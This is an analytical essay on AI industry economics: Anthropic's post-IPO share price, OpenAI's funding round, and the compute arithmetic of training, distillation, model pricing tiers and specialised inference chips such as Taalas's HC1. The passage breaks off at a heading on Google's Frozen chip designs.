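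But investors could have cared a great deal about capability and still sold. Few customers pay for mathematical proofs, and people who had just valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion already expected its models to do remarkable things. Newly listed shares are also erratic. The "17% rise" on the first day compares the close with the price Anthropic had set beforehand. *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, and anyone who bought then had lost 13% by the close. Moadel points to Anthropic's unusual governance and to selling restrictions whose expiry will let more shares onto the market.

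Huang's return may have helped Nvidia and hurt Anthropic. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, notes that Huang supports open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's and run on Nvidia's chips. If traders sold for this reason, the fall in Anthropic's stock reflected concern about its lead, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The claim that valuations depend on continued progress is much harder to test, because progress never stopped. The best evidence from the autumn is the reasoning of market analysts. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX told Reuters that slower data-centre construction could hold back Anthropic's development, and therefore its revenue and value. Her reasoning explicitly ties the company's value to capability improvement, though she is only one analyst. If she is right, political opposition to data centres could matter to investors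 partly because it slows progress, so the two explanations for the fall partly overlap.

Prices also stayed high. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite was only 12% below its record, and two weeks later Anthropic sold shares at a valuation 55% higher than in its May funding round. So we can't tell from the autumn how far prices would have fallen without the progress, and they might have fallen much further.

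Anthropic's price after that is unclear because published figures conflict. ABC Bourse put the shares at about $120 on December 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that they closed at $91.88 on December 4, up 10.98%, which implies a close of about $83 on December 3. The lower figures are more consistent with late November prices. If they are right, Anthropic was worth about $1.65 trillion fully diluted on December 4, not $2.2 trillion, and at a 25% margin it needs to grow about 26% a year rather than 30%.

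### Private and public prices

Anthropic's shares fell 34% from their high on November 19 to their low on November 24, while OpenAI's value appeared to hold at $1.25 trillion, mostly because OpenAI was still private. When demand for a listed company's shares weakens, the price falls until someone buys, whereas a private company can keep its price and sell fewer shares.

OpenAI seems to have cut both its price and the size of its round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that it had lowered its price by October 25, before the steepest market falls, and still hoped to raise up to $30 billion. By November 2 the target was $20 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), from the investment site HedgeCo, reports that some investors reduced their allocations when asked to commit. A month later, *OpenAI lowers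 funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still having trouble closing the round and that backers doubted the price. Because the round shrank while the valuation stayed the same, the size of the round is better evidence of demand. Some of the doubts were probably about OpenAI itself, given its flat revenue.

An out-of-date private price can also be too low. In spring 2026, The Information compared OpenAI, valued at $852 billion with a run rate of $24 billion, with Anthropic, valued at $380 billion with a run rate of $30 billion. Those figures give sales multiples of 36 and 13. But Anthropic's valuation dated from February, when its run rate was less than half as high, so its multiple then was above 25. Its next round, in May, valued it at $965 billion, two and a half times as much. The multiple of 13 had made investors' expectations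 for Anthropic look much lower than they were.

Public and private valuations showed no clear gap in late November. At $79 a share, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 18 times its October run rate, the same as OpenAI's multiple when partner sales are counted in full. However, OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, so public investors might well have valued it at a lower multiple. Private investors may also accept a higher price because their shares come with extra protections.

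### Labs valued without revenue

A few labs have been worth billions of dollars with almost nothing to sell, so their valuations can't depend on present customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has promised that its first product will be superintelligence. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025. They valued Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, at $12 billion in July 2025, before it had released a product.

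These prices depend on new capabilities more clearly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's do, but investors can pay them without thinking success is likely. To return 12% a year, $32 billion must grow to about $99 billion in ten years. The worked example requires a company worth about $4 trillion in the same period. If Safe Superintelligence had a 1 in 40 chance of becoming that company and would otherwise be worth nothing, $32 billion would be a fair price. If it had to sell half of itself to pay for computing along the way, the chance would need to be 1 in 20.

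Even a failed lab may be worth something, because other companies want its researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. So investors may have valued the company at $32 billion partly because researchers like its own are scarce.

### A forecast from April 2025

*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay from April 2025, used the differences between AI labs' valuations to argue that Wall Street expected AI to be no more transformative than the search engine. OpenAI was valued at $260 billion before new investment, about four times Anthropic's $61.5 billion and eight times Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion. If investors were mainly betting on superintelligence, the essay argued, they had no obvious reason to think OpenAI was four times as likely as Anthropic to build it. It argued that OpenAI's advantage was its brand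 and huge number of users, so investors valued it more highly mostly because they were betting it would become another Google or Meta.

This was a reasonable account of prices at the time. Anthropic sold shares at 24 times that valuation 19 months later, and investors who had confidently expected this would have paid far more in 2025. They could have expected transformative AI but doubted that the labs would keep the profits, so the price they paid doesn't show that they thought it unlikely.

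The essay did less well as a forecast. It responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress in which OpenAI was worth $1 trillion after a year, on revenue of only $26 billion. The essay described the scenario's finances as somewhat unrealistic, but by spring 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion on a revenue run rate of $24 billion, close to both of the scenario's figures.

The essay predicted that investors would force the labs to concentrate on making money within 12 to 18 months, and that progress would slow as talent and computing power moved from research into products. The labs did become more commercial, with advertisements in ChatGPT and a profitable quarter at Anthropic, but their models improved faster than before. The essay assumed that a superhuman AI researcher would bring in no money until it led to general AI, and that the profits would be in work such as customer service.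 Coding turned out to be both the product companies paid most for and a large part of AI research, so Anthropic could pursue revenue and faster progress with the same models.

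## Model size, distillation and the cost of serving

To serve a model more cheaply, a lab usually has to spend money first, for instance on better software or on training a smaller model, and then saves a little on every token. The longer it serves the model, the more it saves, so a lab that expects to replace the model soon because of rapid progress has reason to spend less upfront than one that expects a plateau.

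### The break-even rule

Work that makes a model cheaper to run pays for itself if

s × q × m > F

Here s is the saving per token, q the number of tokens served each month, m the number of months the lab keeps serving the model, and F the fixed cost of the work.

Suppose engineers can save $0.20 per million tokens on a model that serves 45 trillion tokens a month. The lab would save $9 million a month, or $54 million in total if it replaces the model after six months and $216 million if it keeps it for 24. If the project costs $100 million, the lab would lose $46 million in the first case and gain $116 million in the second.

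Savings begin only when the work is ready, so if the engineers need two of the six months, the saving drops to $36 million. Some work also carries over to later models, as better general-purpose serving software often does, so m can be much longer than the life of any one model. A lab that replaces its models quickly should therefore prefer such work to improvements that fit only the current model, of which chips built around one model are the extreme case.

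### How many operations training and serving take

Researchers usually measure computing work in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Training begins with the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

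training ≈ 6 × N × D

serving ≈ 2 × N × T

N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, which can be far below its total because many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. D is the number of training tokens, and T is the number of tokens served, including those the customer sends. Serving uses more compute than training when 2NT exceeds 6ND, or when T exceeds 3D, whatever the size of the model.

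Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 septillion operations (9 × 10²⁴). If the model then serves 45 trillion tokens a month, three times the number it was trained on, each month of serving takes as much compute as the whole training run.

| Septillions of operations | 6-month life | 24-month life |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 9 |
| Serving | 54 | 216 |
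| Serving saved by halving N | 27 | 108 |

Halving the model's size therefore saves three times the cost of the training run over six months of serving, and twelve times that cost over two years. But the smaller model would be worse if the lab changed nothing else.

### Smaller models trained for longer

A lab can make up for fewer parameters with more training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

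error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Many combinations of N and D give the same error, and labs first used the formula to find the one that takes the least compute to train. That combination can take a lot of compute to serve. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the compute used for serving and minimized the total. They calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model, and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, would use 28% fewer operations overall by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data.

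With the original Chinchilla constants, a 50-billion-parameter model would need about 39 trillion training tokens to match the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. Training it would take 2.7 septillion more operations, which the lab would save in 18 days of serving the smaller model.

That is probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, and gave some of them far more data than usual. The models kept improving, but more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts. With constants fitted to all those runs, the half-size model would need about 250 trillion training tokens. The extra training would take 65 septillion operations, and the lab would need more than 14 months to recover them.

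| Net saving from halving N, in septillions of operations | 6-month life | 24-month life |
|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla constants | 24 | 105 |
| Constants refitted to longer training | −38 | 43 |

With the refitted constants, halving the model's size is a poor investment if the model is used for six months and a good one if it is used for two years. Neither row is a forecast for a real model, because the refitted constants come from much smaller models and a lab might struggle to find 250 trillion tokens of good text. A smaller cut is much easier to justify. Even with the refitted constants, the lab would recover the cost of making the model a tenth smaller in about two months. So a model's expected life matters more for how much a lab should shrink it than for whether to shrink it at all.

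The lab must also choose N before training, when it can only guess how many tokens customers will want. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) treats this as a weakness of the method. The guess can be badly wrong, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026, when it had to rent half its computing at short notice.

### Costs the formulas leave out

The serving formula omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, so it matters for agents that read whole code repositories. Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to cost, because chips are often less efficient when a model writes its answer one token at a time than when it trains on large batches.

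The 6ND estimate of training compute covers only one successful run. It leaves out failed experiments, though these don't affect the choice between two model sizes if the lab would have run them anyway. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of that work is running the model to produce the attempts, so the compute it needs also rises with N, which gives a lab another reason to keep models small.

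These omissions are large. In the worked example, six months of serving accounts for 86% of all operations. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of computing costs. Both figures can be correct if the final training run is only a small part of what a lab spends on development.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a routine way for labs to make cheaper versions of their own models. It usually goes as follows:

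1. The lab collects prompts similar to the work the student will do.
2. The teacher answers them, and the lab records its answers, with the reasoning that led to them if possible.
3. The lab throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token.
5. It tests the student on new tasks and often trains it further.

The student model can be far smaller than its teacher. MindStudio's *Qwen3.8-4B Distilled* describes how a team called Emprius ran Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 on about 45,000 prompts and trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the recorded reasoning. The student runs on a consumer graphics card.

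A student model learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone, because the reasoning gives it each step to imitate. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许超, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested this with students of Claude Opus 4.8. Students that learned from the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% for those that saw only summaries of the reasoning.

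A student tends to lose breadth as well as factual knowledge, which it has fewer parameters to store. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares two Meta models on tasks that their later training targeted and on tasks it did not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, the model with the larger base did better on the unfamiliar ones. A student can therefore match its teacher on a benchmark and still fail at a customer's more unusual requests.

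### Why distillation can pay within weeks

Suppose the lab in the worked example makes a student model with 10 billion parameters. Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 0.9 septillion operations. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of examples (0.2 septillion), and the student is trained on them (0.06 septillion). The total is about 1.2 septillion operations, or 13% of the number used to train the teacher.

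Serving a token with the student instead of the teacher takes 90% fewer operations. If the student handles half the traffic, the lab breaks even on distillation in nine days. If it handles only a tenth, breaking even takes about six weeks. Distillation can therefore be worthwhile even if the lab replaces both models within months, whereas halving the size of the main model might not be.

Distillation also lowers the lab's risk of misjudging demand, because the lab can sell the teacher model first, see which requests are common and easy, and then train a student model to handle them.

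Saving computing operations doesn't always raise profit. Suppose serving costs 15% of the price on every model. A coding job that costs a customer $30 on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 then earns the lab $25.50 after serving costs, while the same job at $6 on Sonnet 5.5 earns $5.10. A customer who moves to Sonnet therefore reduces the lab's gross profit by $20.40 per job, unless the lab uses the freed computing capacity to serve four more Sonnet jobs or the customer would otherwise have gone to a rival.

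### When rivals do the distilling

A rival with access to a lab's model can distil it too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and concluded that it greatly shortens their development and lowers its cost. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic's published allegations covered at least 44.8 million exchanges by October, the largest share of them by operators linked to Alibaba.

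SCSP cautions that the counts are Anthropic's own and that a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that distillation shrank it. Its chart of Epoch AI's capability index also shows the American lead growing from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 in November, even though the agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024. Distillation probably helps rivals follow, but it didn't enable them to catch up that year.

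Labs have responded by hiding most of their models' reasoning, training classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and closing or limiting suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Even a 99% cut may not stop narrower projects, because it would leave about 450,000 of 44.8 million exchanges, ten times as many examples as Emprius used. Training a small student model to reason, however, is far easier than catching up with the frontier. Distillers can also turn to a lab with weaker defences.

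Defences against distillation cost labs revenue, because distillers are paying customers. 许超 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid use and called the lost revenue meaningful. At Anthropic's list prices, a trillion tokens brings in from $2 million if all are Sonnet input to $50 million if all are Fable output. Losing the revenue from several trillion tokens would still be small next to $17 billion of quarterly revenue. Protecting even part of a four-month lead is probably worth much more than the lost revenue.

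The defences may also affect how much a lab spends to make serving cheaper. If a rival's copy takes a model's customers after four months instead of six, the $0.20 saving in the first example is worth $36 million rather than $54 million.

Some developers don't want strict rules against distillation. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes an open letter in which technology companies ask policymakers to distinguish the technique from unlawful extraction. A broad ban could affect labs that distil their own models, or companies licensed to distil someone else's.

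### Tiers of models and their prices

Labs now sell several models at very different prices. The last column gives the cost of the earlier coding job, in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Coding job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Anthropic Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| Anthropic Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
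| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $4.25 | $3.35 |
| Meta Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and that customers get no discounts, but token use usually varies and customers usually get some discount. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that Ember costs $0.14 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, while Haiku costs $0.41 for the same score. The two models have the same basic token prices, but Ember writes about a third as many tokens, and Meta charges 60% less for input that the model has already processed.

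Labs also let customers choose how long a model reasons. According to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), Haiku scores 24.6 on the index at $0.09 per task on one setting and 36.2 at $0.41 per task on its highest setting. A lab can therefore sell different levels of quality from one model without training another.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

Meta released Muse Wonder, one of its two most capable models, on October 12, 2026, and Muse Ember four weeks later. Artificial Analysis scored Wonder at 44 and Ember at 36. Wonder cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much as Ember. According to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), Meta says Ember is the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full, the larger version of Wonder. Meta may have distilled Ember from Wonder Full, but a large model can also help train another model in other ways, such as by writing exercises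 or grading answers. Meta has distilled other models. Doubleword's *meta-models/Muse-Glimmer-30B* lists one with 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse Spark.

Ember loses much less on some tasks than on others. Artificial Analysis found that it matched Wonder on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with both scoring 68.1%. Meta reports 37.8% for Ember on what appears to be the same test, perhaps because it used stricter scoring. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered 21.1% of factual questions correctly, against 34.7% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them.

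Ember also competes with Meta's own models. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37, one point more than Ember, and costs 12.5 times as much for input and 8.5 times as much for output. Artificial Analysis had called Spark 1.3 the cheapest model at its level only ten weeks before Ember came out. Meta would have had little time to recover the cost of any work done specifically to make Spark 1.3 cheaper to run.

These are all prices, and Meta doesn't publish its serving costs. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how the company has positioned itself as a low-cost competitor since it began selling access to its models in July, and its advertising profits would let it sell below cost for a long time. The fiftyfold price difference therefore doesn't prove that Ember costs a fiftieth as much to run.

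### Routing work between models

Wonder costs $6.81 more per task than Ember, which is about the price of four minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If the difference is worth paying on only some tasks, a company can send each task to the cheapest model likely to succeed, or try the small model first and use the large one only if the small one fails.

If automatic tests can detect a failure at almost no cost, trying Ember first saves money if it succeeds on more than about 2% of tasks. If the engineer has to spend three minutes checking every answer from either model, at $5 per check, trying Ember first saves money only if it succeeds on at least 43% of tasks. Trying the small model first therefore suits programming, where tests are often automatic, better than legal advice, where someone has to read the answer.

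Large models can also delegate parts of a task to small ones. Meta designed Ember for work that agents do repeatedly, such as extracting data, calling software tools and parsing long documents. Saoud Rizwan, founder of the coding tool Cline, recommends it as a "subagent" under a stronger model for teams that want to cut costs.

### Why labs restrict their largest models

Some models are too expensive, or too valuable for training other models, to offer to everyone. Meta limits Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of its coding product. In its consumer app, Meta will offer Wonder to subscribers first, and it plans to use the model to develop specialised models for all users. Artificial Analysis noted that Meta also limited the release of Muse Spark 1.3's highest setting in September and announced no price for it.

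In the formulas, a model that serves few customers has a small T, so almost all of its cost is training, and the lab gains little by making it smaller. If the lab uses it mainly to teach other models, it can make the model as large as training allows and serve most customers with the students. Keeping the model from the public also makes it harder for rivals to distil. But the lab then earns little from it directly and has to recover its cost through the students' lower prices.

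### Whether labs neglect cheap serving

Investors pay for growth, and labs have grown mainly by releasing better models, so one might expect labs to put little effort into cutting serving costs. Anthropic's accounts partly support this. Serving cost at most $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Halving that would have saved at most $1.2 billion, or about 7% of revenue, while quarterly revenue rose by almost $7 billion between the first and second quarters. A lab with a limited number of good engineers might reasonably put them on the next model.

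That comparison counts only the money saved, but a lab short of chips gains much more from cheaper serving. Anthropic earned about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving. If customers were waiting, computing worth $1.2 billion could have brought in as much as $8 billion. In the break-even rule, s is then the revenue a freed chip could earn, which is several times the cost of running it. The real figure would be lower, because some customers would pay less and cloud partners would take their share. Still, cheaper serving lets a lab short of chips grow faster, so investors who want growth also have reason to reward it.

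Recent releases suggest that labs aren't neglecting the cost of running their models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%, and Haiku 5.5, released soon after, cut running costs by 75% according to the site 华尔街见闻. In the summer, Opus 5 scored 61 on an older version of the Intelligence Index at $2.03 per task, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. In July, Artificial Analysis found that three new models had matched or beaten a week-old price of $0.32 per task within eight days.

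Most of this is better evidence of competition than of scarcity. A lab that can't serve all its customers has reason to use less computing per token, but little reason to charge less, since it could sell everything at the old price. Usage limits, restricted releases and $5 billion of short-notice computing are signs of a shortage. Price cuts suggest that a lab fears losing customers, and thomaaaskirk argues that this pressure grows as newer models use more tokens and push up customers' bills. Scarcity and competition both seem to affect labs, but not all in the same way. Anthropic has been short of computing, while Meta came late to the market and needs customers.

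Labs tend to build more capable models first and cheaper ones later. Wonder came before Ember, for example, and a student model can't be distilled until its teacher exists. Spending on capability therefore also leads to cheaper models later, because a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. If capability stopped improving across the industry, labs would have no better teachers to distill from. But each model would stay in use longer, so slower ways of cutting costs, such as training a half-size model on far more data, would have time to recover their upfront expense.

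## How far to specialise chips when models keep changing

Labs can also lower their serving costs by using more specialised chips. A chip that runs only one kind of model needs much less circuitry and data movement than a general chip, so it produces more tokens for the same money and electricity. But it loses some or all of its value once the lab changes the part of the model that its circuits were designed for.

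### What each kind of chip fixes in advance

Labs do most of their work on general accelerators, such as Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. These chips can train and serve almost any model. Even so, they are somewhat specialised, because they have circuits for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times its energy efficiency. Google could keep specialising in this way through many generations of models because they all relied on matrix multiplication.

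Cerebras and Groq make chips for serving models quickly. A Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of fast memory right beside its computing circuits, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Its owner can still load a new model as software. But its memory is limited, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, would need 23 wafers before counting any memory for users' conversations.

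Etched, a California startup, went further in 2024 when it announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, the family of model designs behind nearly all large language models. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Labs still use transformers but keep modifying them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, replaced the usual attention calculation in three quarters of its layers with one that needs less computation. A transformer chip could run such a model poorly if its designers built it for too narrow a range of transformers.

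A chip can also fix the architecture of one company's models while still accepting new parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The most specialised chips have the parameters built into the circuit too.

| Kind of chip | What it fixes | What its owner can still change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accelerator | Circuits for matrix arithmetic | Almost everything | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium |
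| Fast-serving chip | Fast memory beside the computing circuits | The model | Cerebras, Groq |
| Chip for one family of architectures | The transformer's calculations | Which transformer it runs | Etched Sohu |
| Chip for one model line | Part of the line's architecture | The parameters | Google's planned Frozen v2 |
| Chip for one model | Architecture and parameters | Small additions to the model | Taalas HC1, Google's first Frozen design |

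### Why moving parameters costs so much

A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip needs every active parameter for each token. Most accelerators keep the parameters in separate memory chips, which are much denser and cheaper than memory on the processor itself. The accelerator therefore has to fetch billions of parameters again for every token. According to AI Central, modern accelerators use roughly 90% of their energy to move data.

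Fetching also limits speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A chip serving a single user has to read all of them from memory for each token it generates. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can't generate more than about 500 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic is. The actual speed was 353 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck*.

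Labs get around much of this problem by batching, or answering many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch. If a B200 could serve 64 users at 353 tokens a second each, it would produce about 22,600 tokens a second in total. Peake explains that the chip must still read the stored record of each user's conversation separately, so long conversations eventually become the bottleneck.

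Because of batching, a specialised chip can be many times faster for each user without being nearly as many times cheaper per token.

### Taalas and the chip that is a model

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, wired Llama 3.1 8B permanently into its first chip, the HC1. The chip generates 16,960 tokens a second for one user, 48 times as fast as the B200 and 8.6 times as fast as Cerebras, which reaches 1,981 on the same model. Groq reaches about 600, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. The figures for the HC1 and the B200 are Taalas's own measurements.

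The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains how Taalas's chip works, as far as the company will disclose it. The parameters sit in read-only memory that is fixed in the chip's wiring at the factory. A single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them, so the parameter doesn't have to be moved. Ordinary rewritable memory on the same chip holds the users' conversations. A card uses about 200 watts and needs neither liquid cooling nor the stacked memory that GPUs depend on.

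Some of the HC1's speed comes from using less precise numbers. Bajic, who co-founded and runs Taalas, acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip stores its parameters in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse. At 3 bits each, the parameters would take up only 3 gigabytes, and a B200 that could use them in that form would have a ceiling of about 2,700 tokens a second instead of 500. The HC1 would still be more than six times as fast. Bajic expects the next generation to lose less quality because it will use a standard 4-bit format.

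The savings in energy and money are smaller than the difference in speed. A B200 uses about 1,000 watts, so with 64 users it would produce roughly 23 tokens per joule, compared with about 85 for the HC1. The HC1's advantage is therefore nearly four to one, and larger batches would reduce it. AI Central reports that Taalas claims a cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens, a little over a third of the roughly 2 cents that Nvidia's Blackwell chips achieve on comparable models.

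The HC1's owner can't replace the model, but can modify it with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that work alongside the fixed ones. If W is a fixed table of parameters, the chip calculates

output = W × input + B × A × input

where A and B are narrow tables that the owner can train. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, adapters of width 16 add 131,072 parameters to nearly 17 million, or less than 1%. This is enough to teach a model a company's terminology or the format of its documents. It is unlikely to turn last year's model into this year's.

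Taalas's approach is less proven for large models. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and the company expects its second generation, the HC2, to hold 20 billion. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion parameters per chip, a one-trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips, and Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 would need 120. The chips would also have to pass data to each other for every token, and AI Central points out that Taalas has yet to show that this works efficiently even for a 70-billion-parameter model.

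### Two months from parameters to chip

Designing and manufacturing a new chip often takes years. Taalas shortens this by leaving most of the chip unchanged. Factories build chips in layers, and only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. Bajic claims that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months.

Reports differ on what the two months include. The Next Platform describes them as the time from parameters to working cards. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes them as the time to tape-out, when a company sends its finished design to the factory, so manufacturing would take additional time. Taalas launched the HC1 about 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1. It was still developing its whole method during that time, so later chips should take much less time to produce,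 but the two-month figure is still mostly a promise.

AMD evidently valued this promise. It announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026) and completed the purchase on November 17. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) cites AMD's quarterly report for the price, which was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, with up to about $1.4 billion of that depending on conditions. Taalas had spent only $30 million to develop its first product. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AMD was also buying Taalas's two-month design cycle and experienced team, while AI tools are making it far cheaper to start a new chip design.

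AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, possibly for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. A small model hardwired into a chip could write the drafts almost instantly. The large model would reject the small model's errors, so they would waste some time but wouldn't reach the user. The small model could therefore stay in service longer than if it answered users directly.

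### Counting the months a chip is useful

A specialised chip starts saving money only once it is running. With that delay, the break-even rule for serving costs becomes

s × q × (L − d) > F

where L is the number of months before the lab replaces the model, d is the number of months between finishing the model and having the chips, and the other letters mean the same as before (the saving per token, the tokens served each month and the fixed cost). A model with a 12-month life and a chip that takes two months leave ten useful months. If the chip takes 18 months, it arrives half a year after the lab has retired the model. At the earlier example's saving of $9 million a month, the quick chip saves $90 million and the slow one saves nothing.

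The fixed cost may be low. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the chips would cost $10 million, which the lab in the example would recover in about five weeks of use.

The lab also has to buy enough chips to serve all its customers, and must replace them when it replaces the model. A general accelerator can serve one model after another for perhaps five years. To make up for its shorter life, the specialised chip has to produce more tokens per month for each dollar of hardware, by a factor of at least

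60 ÷ (L − d)

| What the chip fixes | Life of the fixed part | Delay | Useful months | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a flagship model | 12 months | 2 months | 10 | 6 times |
| Parameters of a flagship model | 6 months | 2 months | 4 | 15 times |
| Parameters of a flagship model | 12 months | 18 months | 0 | No advantage is enough |
| Parameters of a small, steady model | 36 months | 2 months | 34 | 1.8 times |
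| Architecture of a model line | 36 months | 18 months | 18 | 3.3 times |

These requirements are somewhat too strict, because old accelerators earn less than new ones and because specialised chips also save electricity. Even so, the payoff depends heavily on how long the model stays in use. Bajic claims the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware. If that figure compares systems with equal total output, the chip pays off even for a flagship model that lasts six months. If the real advantage is a third as large, the chip must stay useful for nine months to pay off.

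The same problem affects any quoted cost per token. Suppose Taalas calculated its 0.75 cents by assuming a chip runs for 12 months, and nearly all of that is hardware cost. If the chip were useful for only ten months, the cost would be 0.9 cents. If it were useful for four, the cost would be 2.25 cents, slightly more than on Nvidia's chips.

### How long customers keep a model

Taalas's supporters expect models to stay in use long enough to justify chips specialised for them. The Next Platform wrote in February 2026 that the time between major releases was getting longer. That now looks doubtful, since Anthropic alone released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 in the following months.

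AI Central argues more convincingly that companies replace models less often than labs release them. This fits DoorDash's estimate that replacing one deeply integrated model would take six months, and customers' reluctance to rely on models that Anthropic may retire.

Chips that hold one model's parameters are harder to justify for the leading labs, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Such chips would have been useful for about four months before most of the paid work moved to newer models. A company that runs a small open-weight model on its own servers is a much better customer for them, because once a model summarises Airbnb's support calls well enough, for example, a more capable one adds little.

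Small models also face competition, as Meta showed when it undercut Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Ember after ten weeks. But a company that already owns hardwired chips can keep running them cheaply. A ten-card Taalas server uses 2,500 watts, or 250 watts per card, so the electricity for a million tokens on one card would cost about 0.04 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million output tokens for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model. The chips would be worth running for years if the old model were still good enough for the job and the owner had no better use for the space and power.

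### Google's two Frozen designs

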